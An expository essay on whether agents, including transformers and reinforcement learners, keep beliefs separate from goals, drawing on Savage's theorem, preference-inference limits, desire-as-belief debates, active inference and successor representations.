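In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by simple processes with hidden states. Because they knew each process, they could calculate the correct belief state after any sequence and check whether the network's internal activity contained it.

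One example is a process that repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who has just seen 01 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who has just seen 10 can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give each digit a 50% chance, but they hold different beliefs and should make different predictions about later digits. One might expect a network trained only to predict the next digit to discard that difference.

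For a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and Shai and colleagues recovered the same fractal from the network's activity using linear regression. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence. In another process, many different beliefs implied the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) also reports that trained networks consistently found the most compact belief representation available.

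Large language models appear to do something similar with processes that are new to them in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They could read the correct belief state from the models' activity with a peak *R*² of between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the representation of one belief with that of another, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

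These results call for some caution. *Beliefs in feedback* notes that the accuracy of a linear readout reflects both what the network represents and what the readout itself can learn. Balcells and colleagues used several controls for this, but could not establish that information in the belief state beyond the next-token prediction affects the models' later predictions. They also selected processes that the models predicted well.

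A bigger limitation is that these networks only made predictions and did not have to choose actions for a reward. The experiments therefore show that training can produce an estimator, but not that it keeps the estimator apart from a controller. The language model that Okcu and colleagues studied in a grid world did have to act. Before the model began reasoning, they could tell from its activity whether it held the key, with 100% accuracy in situations the readout had not been trained on. If the model worked like the agent in the theorem, changing its represented beliefs should have changed its moves to match. But the edits they tried gave only limited control over its actions, whereas inserting reasoning text from a different decision strongly redirected them. The edits may have missed the representation that the model uses, so this does not prove that it lacks a separate belief state. It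 does mean that researchers can read facts from an agent's activity without having found the representation that its choices depend on.

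## Why behaviour alone does not show which part is belief and which is goal

The separation principle starts with a reward and gives the best way to act. An observer usually has the reverse problem of working out what an agent believes and wants from what it does. Many decision theorists have looked for the solution in a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954.

### Savage's theorem and the umbrella

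In Savage's framework, an *act* assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for instance, keeps a walker dry if it rains and merely occupies a hand if it doesn't. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, a probability function *p* and a utility function *u* describe them. The agent prefers whichever act *f* has the higher expected utility:

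*EU*(*f*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

where *f*(*s*) is the consequence of the act in state *s*. One axiom requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another requires it to ignore any state in which the acts it is comparing have the same consequence. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

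The theorem turns bets into a measure of belief only if the prize is worth the same to the bettor whatever happens. Suppose $10 is worth the same to a woman in rain and in dry weather. If she doesn't care whether she wins it when it rains or when it stays dry, then *p* gives rain a probability of 0.5.

Suppose a walker can take an umbrella, which is worth something to him only in rain, or keep his hands free, which is worth something only in the dry. Two descriptions fit his choice equally well:

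| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of dry weather | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worth of the umbrella in rain | 4 | 2.5 |
| Worth of free hands in the dry | 2 | 5 |
| Expected value of the umbrella | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 |
| Expected value of free hands | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

The second description multiplies the probability of rain by 1.6 and divides the value of the umbrella by 1.6. It also multiplies the probability of dry weather by 0.4 and divides the value of free hands by 0.4. Probability times value stays the same in both cases, so the two descriptions predict the same choice. The walker's choice therefore doesn't show whether he expects rain or just hates getting wet.

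This ambiguity remains even when an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, as Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D*. One of the axioms seems to prevent it. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, that axiom requires that an agent's preference between two fixed consequences does not depend on which event has occurred. The walker violates it, since he would rather have the umbrella in rain and free hands in the dry. The woman with the $10 bets prefers more money whatever the weather, so she satisfies it, but her indifference still has more than one explanation. It fits equal probabilities, with $10 worth 1 in either weather, and it also fits a 0.8 probability of rain, with $10 worth 0.625 in rain and 2.5 in the dry, because each bet is then worth 0.5. Savage's probabilities are unique only if the worth of a consequence is the same in every state, and no set of bets can establish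 that it is. Baccelli points out that one could attribute the same beliefs to every agent who satisfies the axioms and attribute all their differences to utility.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help either. Suppose dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' rule, seeing them raises the walker's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.75 under the first description and from 0.8 to about 0.92 under the second. The umbrella is now worth six times as much as free hands under both descriptions, so he makes the same choices.

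This ambiguity affects beliefs much more than desires. In each state that matters to the agent's choices, rescaling preserves the agent's ranking of the consequences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Rescaling could not, for example, make the walker prefer to get soaked. Baccelli concludes that such choices largely identify desires but leave beliefs essentially unidentified.

Observing a richer set of choices can help separate belief from goal. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes a model in which agents choose actions together with bets on their effects, and their preferences determine unique probabilities. Actions can change probabilities in this model, which helps rule out alternatives. For example, a farmer might give frost a probability of 0.5, or 0.2 if she lights heaters. An observer who rescales her probabilities of frost and no frost from 0.5 and 0.5 to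 0.8 and 0.2 multiplies them by 1.6 and 0.4, and has to use the same factors when the heaters are on. This rescaling fails because it then gives 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 for frost and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for no frost, which do not add up to 1. But Baccelli shows that if the value of an outcome can also depend on the act that led to it, that dependence can cancel out the act's effect on the probabilities, and the same choices again fit more than one set of probabilities.

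### Wei Dai's question

If many ways of separating beliefs from values fit the same choices, it is unclear why people use the one they do. Wei Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, asked why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values. He thought this mattered because people treat beliefs as more objective than values. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity wanted, replacing people's mistaken beliefs but treating their values with much more respect. An arbitrary boundary between beliefs and values would make the choice of what to correct arbitrary too.

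Part of Wei Dai's puzzle is why preferences roughly satisfy *independence*, which means that what someone prefers in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. For example, if a coin toss decides which fruit a woman gets, and she prefers an apple to an orange on heads, she should still prefer it whatever she would get on tails. Without independence, nobody could value each possible world separately and then take a weighted average. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that two probability functions can represent the same preferences, so the rest of the puzzle is why people use one probability function and one utility function instead.

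Wei Dai suggested that the usual form saves work, because new evidence changes only the probabilities, whereas two probability functions would both need updating. It may also help people communicate when they start from similar beliefs and differ mainly in their values, because a trusted expert can tell them a conclusion without passing on all the evidence. Another commenter argued that beliefs free of values are easier to reuse in planning and inference. The household robot can use its map for both charging and cleaning, but a list of places worth visiting when the battery is low helps only with charging. These are good reasons to build an agent with separate beliefs and values, but they don't show that every capable agent has them.

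Some commenters denied that animals or people have separate beliefs and goals. Suppose someone burns a dog with a hot poker whenever it barks, and it barks less. The dog may have learned that barking leads to pain, or it may have come to value barking less. One commenter suggested that the connections that trigger barking simply weaken, which fits either description. Another replied that the dog's real value, avoiding pain, never changed.

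### Every goal fits every behaviour

Savage's theorem takes the agent's preferences as known. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume only that the observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. They describe the system by an imagined environment, which represents its beliefs, and a goal, which is an event in that environment. They prove that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best one for some such description, and usually for many. For example, any deterministic system can be described as believing that it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently.

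Even a sensible description can mislead an observer about an agent's beliefs. In an example adapted from theirs, a robot has to get at least one warning through to its owner. It sends the first by radio, which it thinks has a 90% chance of working, and gets no confirmation. It should send the second by telephone, because if the radio works, the first warning has already arrived. An observer who did not know that one warning was enough might conclude that the robot thinks the radio is broken.

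Real agents also make mistakes, so even more descriptions fit their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer already knows the person's complete policy π, so more observation would add nothing. The observer must find the right pair among all those for which *p*(*R*) = π.

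Every possible reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour π, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output π. This makes it risky for a machine to try to serve the person's goals, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Consider a man who diets all day and eats cake every evening. All these pairs fit his behaviour:

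| Goal | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| Losing weight | Plans sensibly but gives in to nearby food |
| None, since every outcome is worth 0 | Follows his actual policy whatever the goal |
| Doing exactly what he does at each moment | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding exactly what he does at each moment | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Gaining weight | Treats every goal as its opposite, then plans as in the first row |

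The middle three pairs are *degenerate* because they just restate the man's policy. They are also among the simplest. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to it. If the shortest program for his policy were 1,000,000 bits long, a degenerate pair might take 1,000,100 bits. The sensible pair, in the first row, might take 1,050,000 because it also has to specify how far each of his choices falls short of his goal. The reversed pair, in the last row, is about as simple as the sensible one because it only adds two minus signs.

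Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the degenerate and reversed pairs for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how large this effect is, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that people disagree about what counts as rational, so choosing a sensible pair adds information that the policy does not contain.

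The conjecture could be wrong. If the man's brain contains a goal and a planner, the shortest program for his behaviour might use them to choose his actions, and the sensible pair would then be almost as short as the policy. But the reversed pair would be just as short, so we still could not tell from simplicity whether he wants to lose weight or gain it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either, because a planner that ignores the goal runs about as fast as the policy alone.

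This ambiguity does not matter for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. But a machine that acts on a theory about someone's goals will act differently depending on which theory it holds, even if the theories predict the same behaviour. If it thought the man wanted to lose weight, it would hide the cake, and if it thought he wanted to gain weight, it would bake another. Savage's axioms exclude the reversed goal because they take the agent's choices to express its preferences. Without that assumption, the agent's desires become as ambiguous as its beliefs.

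### Motivated reasoning and the entangled mind

A more radical view is that people's beliefs, values and decision rules are entangled, so there are no separate parts for an observer to find. In *motivated reasoning*, for example, people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. A comment on Wei Dai's post describes someone who thinks global warming is unlikely to cause serious problems but favours a high carbon tax as insurance. The commenter expects this person to have trouble making others understand the position, because listeners judge each claim by whether it threatens their interests.

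On the standard account, people have separate beliefs and values, and biases are additional errors. Supporters of the entangled view object that this account needs a new correction for every bias, which is often a sign of a poor model. They add that people, like a robot with limited memory, must use shortcuts, and that what people care about influences what they check.

Defenders of the standard account can reply that biases are departures from an ideal in which beliefs and values are separate. Calling a judgement biased requires saying what the evidence supported, whatever the person hoped. People can also move closer to the ideal, for instance by judging a study's methods before they read its result. This reply treats the division as a standard for good reasoning, which survives even if human beliefs and values do not operate separately. The objection about corrections is more damaging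 to the standard account as a prediction of what people will do.

Motivated reasoning is also hard to identify from behaviour. Suppose a voter thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a source she expects to be right 90% of the time asserts it, her probability rises to 90%. If a political opponent she expects to be right half the time asserts it, her probability stays at 50%. She is following Bayes' rule and distrusts the source, though she may seem to be resisting unwelcome evidence. Similarly, a football fan who bets on her team at poor odds may be too optimistic, or she may enjoy money more when her team has won. As with the two robots that had different stakes, the test for distortion is to hold the evidence and its source fixed and vary only what people hope is true.

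### Ways to narrow the possibilities

We can narrow the possibilities by assuming something about how rational the agent is. A common assumption, *noisy rationality*, is that the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If the man eats cake on nine evenings out of ten, cake must then be worth about 2.2 more to him than going without, because *e*²·² is about 9. This assumption allows for random mistakes but not for a man who regularly fails to do what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work in which Owain Evans and colleagues instead infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This method could explain the dieter's behaviour, but it covers only the biases its designers included.

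Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone cannot justify them. They think people must already share some of them, since people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree. Making those shared assumptions explicit is promising, but a machine with a wrong one could become confident about the wrong goal.

In Savage's case, the missing assumption is that a consequence is worth the same in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that the standard description best explains the agent's preferences, and so probably reveals its real beliefs and desires. The assumption is reasonable for a $10 bet on rain, but less so for a $10,000 bet on a house fire, because somebody whose house has burned down needs the money more.

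What people say about their beliefs and goals is also behaviour, so an observer needs assumptions to interpret it. If the walker says he thinks rain is 80% likely, that favours the second description only if the observer assumes that he knows his own mind and is being honest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases.

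Inspecting an agent's mechanism can reveal information that its behaviour does not. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. If Alice were a program, an engineer could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50%.

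This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would be useless without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Experiments on the mechanism can partly answer this. If the variable matches how often Alice wins over many hands, it is probably a belief about winning. If raising it artificially makes her call more often, she probably wants to win, and if she calls less often, she probably wants to lose. Such tests are easiest on a machine whose engineers built its estimator and its reward as separate parts. In a brain or a trained network, including a language model, researchers first have to find the variable.

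## Theories that treat goals as a kind of belief

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that a goal is a kind of belief. In the philosophical version, to desire something is to believe that it would be good. In the neuroscientific version, *active inference*, an agent pursues a goal by predicting that it will succeed and then acting to make the prediction come true. If they are right, an engineer looking for a network's goal should look among its beliefs, and evidence that changes its beliefs could change its goals directly.

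### Desire as a belief about what is good

In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a member of a hiring committee believes that hiring a certain candidate would be good, so she votes for him even though she dislikes him. Her belief seems to have moved her against her desires. A follower of Hume would reply that she also has a calm desire to hire the best candidate. But perhaps that desire is just her belief that hiring him would be good.

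Lewis tested this idea by stating it in decision theory. The *desire-as-belief thesis* says that a rational agent desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good:

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*Å*)

Here *V*(*A*) is how desirable she finds *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *P*(*Å*) is the probability she gives to the claim that *A* is good. Lewis published a proof in 1988 that this equation fails under ordinary changes of belief, when evidence makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that such evidence changes *P*(*Å*) by a linear formula but changes *V*(*A*) by a ratio of two linear formulas, so the two sides become unequal except in trivial cases.

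Lewis gave a simpler proof in *Desire as belief II* (1996). It assumes *invariance*, meaning that learning that *A* is true does not change how much the agent desires *A*. Suppose a woman has applied for a job, *A* is the claim that the firm offers it to her, and *Å* is the claim that an offer would be good. Before she hears from the firm, the thesis sets her desire for the offer at *P*(*Å*). If she learns that she has the offer, the thesis sets it at *P*(*Å* | *A*), the probability that the offer is good given that she has it. Invariance makes these desires equal, so *P*(*Å* | *A*) = *P*(*Å*), which means that learning she has the offer cannot change how likely she thinks it is to be good.

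But other evidence can make the offer informative. Suppose she first gives a 25% probability to each combination of good or bad job and offer or no offer. She then learns that the firm never turns anyone down for its bad jobs, because hardly anyone applies for them. This rules out a bad job with no offer, leaving the other three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that the job is good is now 2/3, but it falls to 1/2 if she gets the offer. The thesis therefore requires her desire to fall when the offer arrives, which violates invariance. Replacing exact equality with near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because the gap can be large.

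### Replies to Lewis

One reply is to give up invariance. The woman has a good reason to want the offer less once she gets it, since it is evidence that the job is bad. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, argue that invariance is implausible in just the cases where Lewis's proof needs it. They agree with him that these three claims cannot all be true:

- The desire for something always equals the belief that it is good.
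- Learning that something is true never changes the desire for it.
- Whether something is true is sometimes evidence about whether it is good.

Someone who thinks desires are beliefs can drop either the second claim or the third. To show that dropping the third is coherent, Bradley and List divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and multiply their probabilities to get the probability of the whole. Factual evidence then never changes beliefs about value. If a woman is 60% confident that honesty matters more than kindness, she stays 60% confident whatever she learns about who lied to whom. The construction works best when *A* describes all the facts, because whether something like a job is good usually depends on further facts, such as the pay, and ordinary evidence about those would still change her opinion of the job.

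This defence saves the thesis by rebuilding the division between knowledge and goals within belief. The agent's basic desires are a separate group of beliefs that factual evidence does not affect.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) makes the stronger objection that invariance conflicts with the decision theory Lewis himself used. In that theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, a claim's desirability is usually understood as how welcome news of it would be. If the applicant is 50% sure of an offer, news of one might be worth 5 and news of a rejection −5. If she is 90% sure, news of an offer is worth only 1 and news of a rejection −9. Once she is certain of the offer, news of it is worth nothing.

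The paper still rejects the simple thesis because that thesis allows only two levels of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had proposed that desire should equal *expected* goodness, so that a 50% chance of an excellent job is more desirable than a 50% chance of a decent one. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. Broome's proposal requires both a probability and a measure of goodness for each possibility, the same two inputs as expected utility.

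Hájek and Pettit found a different gap in Lewis's proof, which assumes that *Å* is the same claim throughout. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, as several theories of ethics imply, *Å* can change with the agent's beliefs and the equation can still hold. Lewis thought this defence was too easy, because some claim will have a probability matching any degree of desire, but nothing makes it a claim about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy defence still counts. The defence would not help an engineer much, though, because *Å* can then depend on the agent's values as well as its beliefs. The engineer would have to know the values to identify the belief that was supposed to replace them.

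Another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion is to use *causal decision theory*, which values an action by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for. The offer is evidence that the job is bad but does not make it bad. Byrne and Hájek argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that Lewis's proof can fail on a causal account of desire. Williams (2010) replies in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that versions of the proof still work under certain assumptions, and that the one causal theory in which the proof cannot be stated has other faults.

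### Acting to make a prediction come true

In active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, an agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit what it observes. It also has a *preference prior*, a distribution that gives high probability to the observations it is meant to seek. To choose an action, it assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions most probably led there.

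It does this by scoring each plan π by its *expected free energy* and favouring plans with low scores. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give a formula that, in slightly different notation, is

*G*(π) = −E[ln *C*(*o*)] − E[*D*(*Q*(*x* | *o*) ‖ *Q*(*x* | π))]

The first term depends on *C*(*o*), the probability of observation *o* in the preference prior, and is small when the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations. The second term is the information the agent expects to gain. *Q*(*x* | π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state *x* before the observation, *Q*(*x* | *o*) is its belief afterwards, and *D* measures how far apart the two are. E is the average over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. Because the formula subtracts the expected information gain, plans from which the agent expects to learn more get lower scores.

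Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show how to turn a reward *R* into a preference prior:

*C*(*o*) = *e*^(β*R*(*o*)) ÷ Σ *e*^(β*R*)

The sum covers all possible outcomes, and β sets how strong the preference is. Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 0 for a flat battery and 2 for a full one, and β is 1. Since *e*⁰ is 1 and *e*² is about 7.39, the probabilities are 1/8.39 = 0.12 for a flat battery and 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 for a full one. These probabilities represent the robot's preferences rather than its estimate of its chances, so it could have this preference prior even if it were almost certain that its battery will be flat.

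Suppose the direct route gives the robot a 60% chance of a full battery and teaches it nothing about the flat. Its score is 0.6 × (−ln 0.88) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.12), or about 0.92. Another route gives only a 55% chance of a full battery but shows the robot whether a door is open, which it thinks is 50% likely. The same calculation gives 1.02 for this route, but subtracting ln 2, or 0.69, for the information gained brings its score down to about 0.33. The robot takes this second route because its score is lower.

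The robot would do this even if the door did not affect any later choice. In the charger problem, by contrast, a reward-maximising robot that was already 90% sure of the room gained nothing by looking. Under expected free energy, that look would have a value of about 0.07 for the information alone.

### Whether the preference is a utility function renamed

Taking the logarithm of the preference prior gives the reward back, apart from a constant:

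−ln *C*(*o*) = −β*R*(*o*) + constant

In the robot's case, 2.13 and 0.13 differ by 2, as the rewards do. Minimising the first term of *G* is therefore the same as maximising expected reward, which supports the critics' claim that the preference prior is a utility function under a new name. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) similarly argues that expected free energy can serve as a negative value function, and uses the connection to learn preferences from experts. Even supporters of active inference accept part of this. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) says that the contrast between rewards and preferences is in one sense "a false distinction", since either can be rewritten as the other.

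The preference also remains a separate input. An engineer could make the robot seek a flat battery by swapping 0.12 and 0.88, without changing its model of the rooms and sensors. The information term doesn't contain *C*. An active inference agent can therefore keep its knowledge and goals as separate as an ordinary planner does.

The complete formula still differs from reward maximisation because, as Sajid and colleagues point out, matching a distribution is different from spending all one's time in the most rewarding state. If the robot can observe its battery directly, the two terms of *G* combine into a measure of how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. A plan that is certain to charge the battery scores 0.13, while a plan with an 88% chance of charging it matches the preference prior exactly and scores 0. The robot chooses the plan with the lower score and risks a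 flat battery, because the formula counts an unpredictable outcome as information.

A stronger preference reduces this effect. With β at 5, the preferred probability of a flat battery falls to about 0.00005. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely strong preferences, the standard method maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further. The standard method scores a first action by adding up the scores of every sequence that begins with it, including sequences the agent would later have reason to abandon. A newer method, *sophisticated inference*, assumes the agent will choose the best action at each later step, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. These proofs assume that the agent knows how its environment works.

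### Whether curiosity follows from the theory

Supporters value active inference mainly because one quantity, expected free energy, accounts for both curiosity and the pursuit of goals. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with designs that add curiosity as an extra component. It also objects that in standard reinforcement learning the reward is outside the agent's inference, so the agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether the reward is correct. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function". The formula reduces to pure information seeking if a designer removes the preferences, and to ordinary expected utility if the designer removes the information term.

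Millidge and colleagues dispute that curiosity follows from the underlying theory. In active inference, perception minimises *variational free energy*, which is lower when beliefs explain the current observation well but includes a penalty for moving far from the agent's previous beliefs. The penalty stops the agent from reading too much into one observation. When Millidge and colleagues extend this formula to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, the penalty remains, and the agent tries to reach its goals while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the expected information gain from their formula gives the expected free energy, so they conclude that the curiosity term is present "by construction".

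Sajid and colleagues answer that alternatives to the standard formula tend to lose the behaviour they want to explain. They keep the formula because active inference deals with curious agents, but acknowledge that the general argument for minimising free energy in the future does not determine how to write it. Choosing an objective because it produces useful behaviour is normal in engineering, but in defending the formula this way they largely concede the critics' point about derivation. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) gives a later derivation from physics, in which the most likely paths of certain systems look as if they maximise information gain and minimise cost. This derivation depends on constraints that define those systems, so it does not show that every agent must behave this way.

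Millidge and colleagues propose instead that an agent minimise the difference between the future it predicts and the future it desires, which produces the same information term. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), summarises later work that generalises this result. Objectives that compare two distributions in this way can produce information-seeking, whereas objectives that only maximise the probability of desired observations do not. A single principle can therefore explain both curiosity and goal pursuit, provided the designer chooses the right one.

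### What happens if preferences change like beliefs

Evidence should change an ordinary belief, but if it changed the preference prior in the same way, an agent could lose its goal by failing to reach it. Suppose the robot treats its preference of 0.88 as though it had seen a full battery in 8.8 of ten observations. If it then sees a flat battery ten times in a row, its preference falls to 8.8/20 = 0.44, and it would now prefer a flat battery to a full one.

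The opposite mistake is to let the preference influence perception. Suppose the battery gauge is right 80% of the time and reads "flat". If the robot previously thought flat and full were equally likely, it should be 80% sure the battery is flat. If it instead used its preference prior as its starting belief, it would be only 35% sure and might not go to the charger.

Active inference models can prevent both mistakes by keeping two distributions. Millidge and colleagues describe an accurate model, which the agent learns from experience and uses to perceive and predict, and a temporary biased copy, which it uses to score plans. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) tries to unify four versions of the formula, and at one step it assumes that the agent's forecast and its target agree about how states produce observations. Under that assumption, wanting a full battery cannot change what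 a gauge reading means. The preference prior is written as a probability, but it has the direction of fit of a desire, like the shopper's list.

Some designers deliberately let agents learn their preferences. The agents that Sajid and colleagues describe can start without preferences and come to prefer the kinds of outcome they have achieved. This avoids the difficulty of specifying a reward, but Sajid and colleagues note that such an agent may settle into behaviour that minimises reward. For example, a robot that often ran out of charge could learn to prefer an empty battery. The method therefore suits a designer who wants an agent with stable habits better than one who needs a particular job done.

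### Goals as models of a desired world

In *On goal-models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests replacing utility functions with *goal-models*, which are the same type of thing as world models but represent how the agent wants the world to be. The idea comes partly from *predictive processing*, a theory of the brain in which beliefs mainly predict observations and goals mainly "predict" actions.

Ngo's main reason is that beliefs and goals in the same format can be compared. If the robot's world model places it in the kitchen with a flat battery and its goal-model places it in the hall with a full one, the robot can list the differences and work to reduce them. A utility function gives each situation a number, which doesn't by itself define a distance between a belief and a goal.

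However, Ngo is dissatisfied with defining a world model by the observations it generates. He compares this to defining a parliament by the laws it produces, which leaves out how it produces them. He also calls his idea inchoate, because he does not know exactly what a world model is. A picture of the desired world also doesn't determine what to do when the agent can reach only part of it. If the robot has time either to charge or to clean the floor, it needs to know which matters more, and a utility function would provide that ranking. Even if Ngo's idea works, beliefs and goals would share a format but remain separate, because the agent still has to know which model describes the world as it is.

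### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Sajid and colleagues compared an active inference agent with two reinforcement learners in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. One learner was model-free and sometimes acted at random to explore. The other was Bayesian and tracked its uncertainty about the environment. All three did well when the environment stayed the same, and the active inference agent coped well when the environment changed. When the researchers removed the reward, the active inference agent still sought information and the model-free learner did not. But the Bayesian learner behaved much like the active inference agent, so exploring without a reward doesn't require active inference. Sajid and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of the concepts.

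Da Costa and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and report that active inference often but not always matched or beat reinforcement learning, with marked improvements in volatile environments. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), citing studies from 2018 to 2021, also describes active inference as often comparable to reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. It adds that most practical active inference agents still need a learned world model and often must plan explicitly, which can take a lot of computation. *JAXbounce* (2026), a Pong-like benchmark meant to take active inference beyond simple environments, leaves more efficient ways of sampling plans to future work.

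Such tests can show whether curiosity or a planning method helps, but they cannot show whether a goal is really a belief, because a reinforcement learner with the same world model and planner, and a bonus equal to expected information gain, would rank plans exactly as the active inference agent does.

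## What reinforcement learning stores about facts and goals

Reinforcement learning agents can behave identically while storing different things, and the difference shows only when the goal or the environment changes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) compares three kinds of agent. A *model-based* agent stores a world model and a separate record of rewards, and calculates values from them whenever it has to choose. A *model-free* agent stores only the values, or a policy. The third kind keeps a record of rewards separate from its *successor representation*, which records how often the agent expects to visit each state in the future.

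### Moving a reward along a fixed route

Suppose an agent always passes through states A, B and C in turn, and C gives a reward of 10. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so C is worth 10, B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and A is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. All three kinds of agent arrive at these values.

If someone moves the reward to B, A is worth 9. A model-based agent that learns what B and C now pay can work this out immediately. A model-free agent still has 8.1 stored for A, with no record of where that number came from, so it has to walk the route again. After each step from state *s* to state *s*′, it updates its stored value:

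*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*R* + 0.9*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *R* is the reward in *s*, and α sets how far the stored value moves towards the new estimate. Even if α is 1, so that each new estimate completely replaces the old one, the agent needs three walks:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward moves | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After the first walk | 8.1 | 19 | 0 |
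| After the second walk | 17.1 | 10 | 0 |
| After the third walk | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The value of B jumps to 19 because the agent finds 10 there and still expects another 10 at C. The mistake reaches A on the second walk and disappears on the third.

The successor representation avoids this. Starting from A, the agent expects one visit to A, 0.9 of a visit to B and 0.81 of a visit to C, after discounting. *Reward Bases* gives the general formula:

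*V* = *Mr*, where *M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …

The list *r* contains the reward in each state, γ is the discount, *T* contains the probabilities of moving between states, and *I* accounts for the agent's current visit. With the reward at C, A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the reward is at B instead, the agent can use the same stored visits to calculate that A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, without walking through the states again.

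*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the idea from individual states to features of states. A household robot might store how much dirty floor and how many chargers it expects to encounter, and multiply each by its current importance. The paper suggests that when either the reward or the environment changes, the agent needs to relearn only the part that changed. If so, the agent's knowledge and goal would be separable in practice.

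### Expected visits depend on the old goal

The suggestion holds in the example because the agent had no choice of route. In general, *T* describes how the agent moves under its current policy, which it learned while pursuing its old goal.

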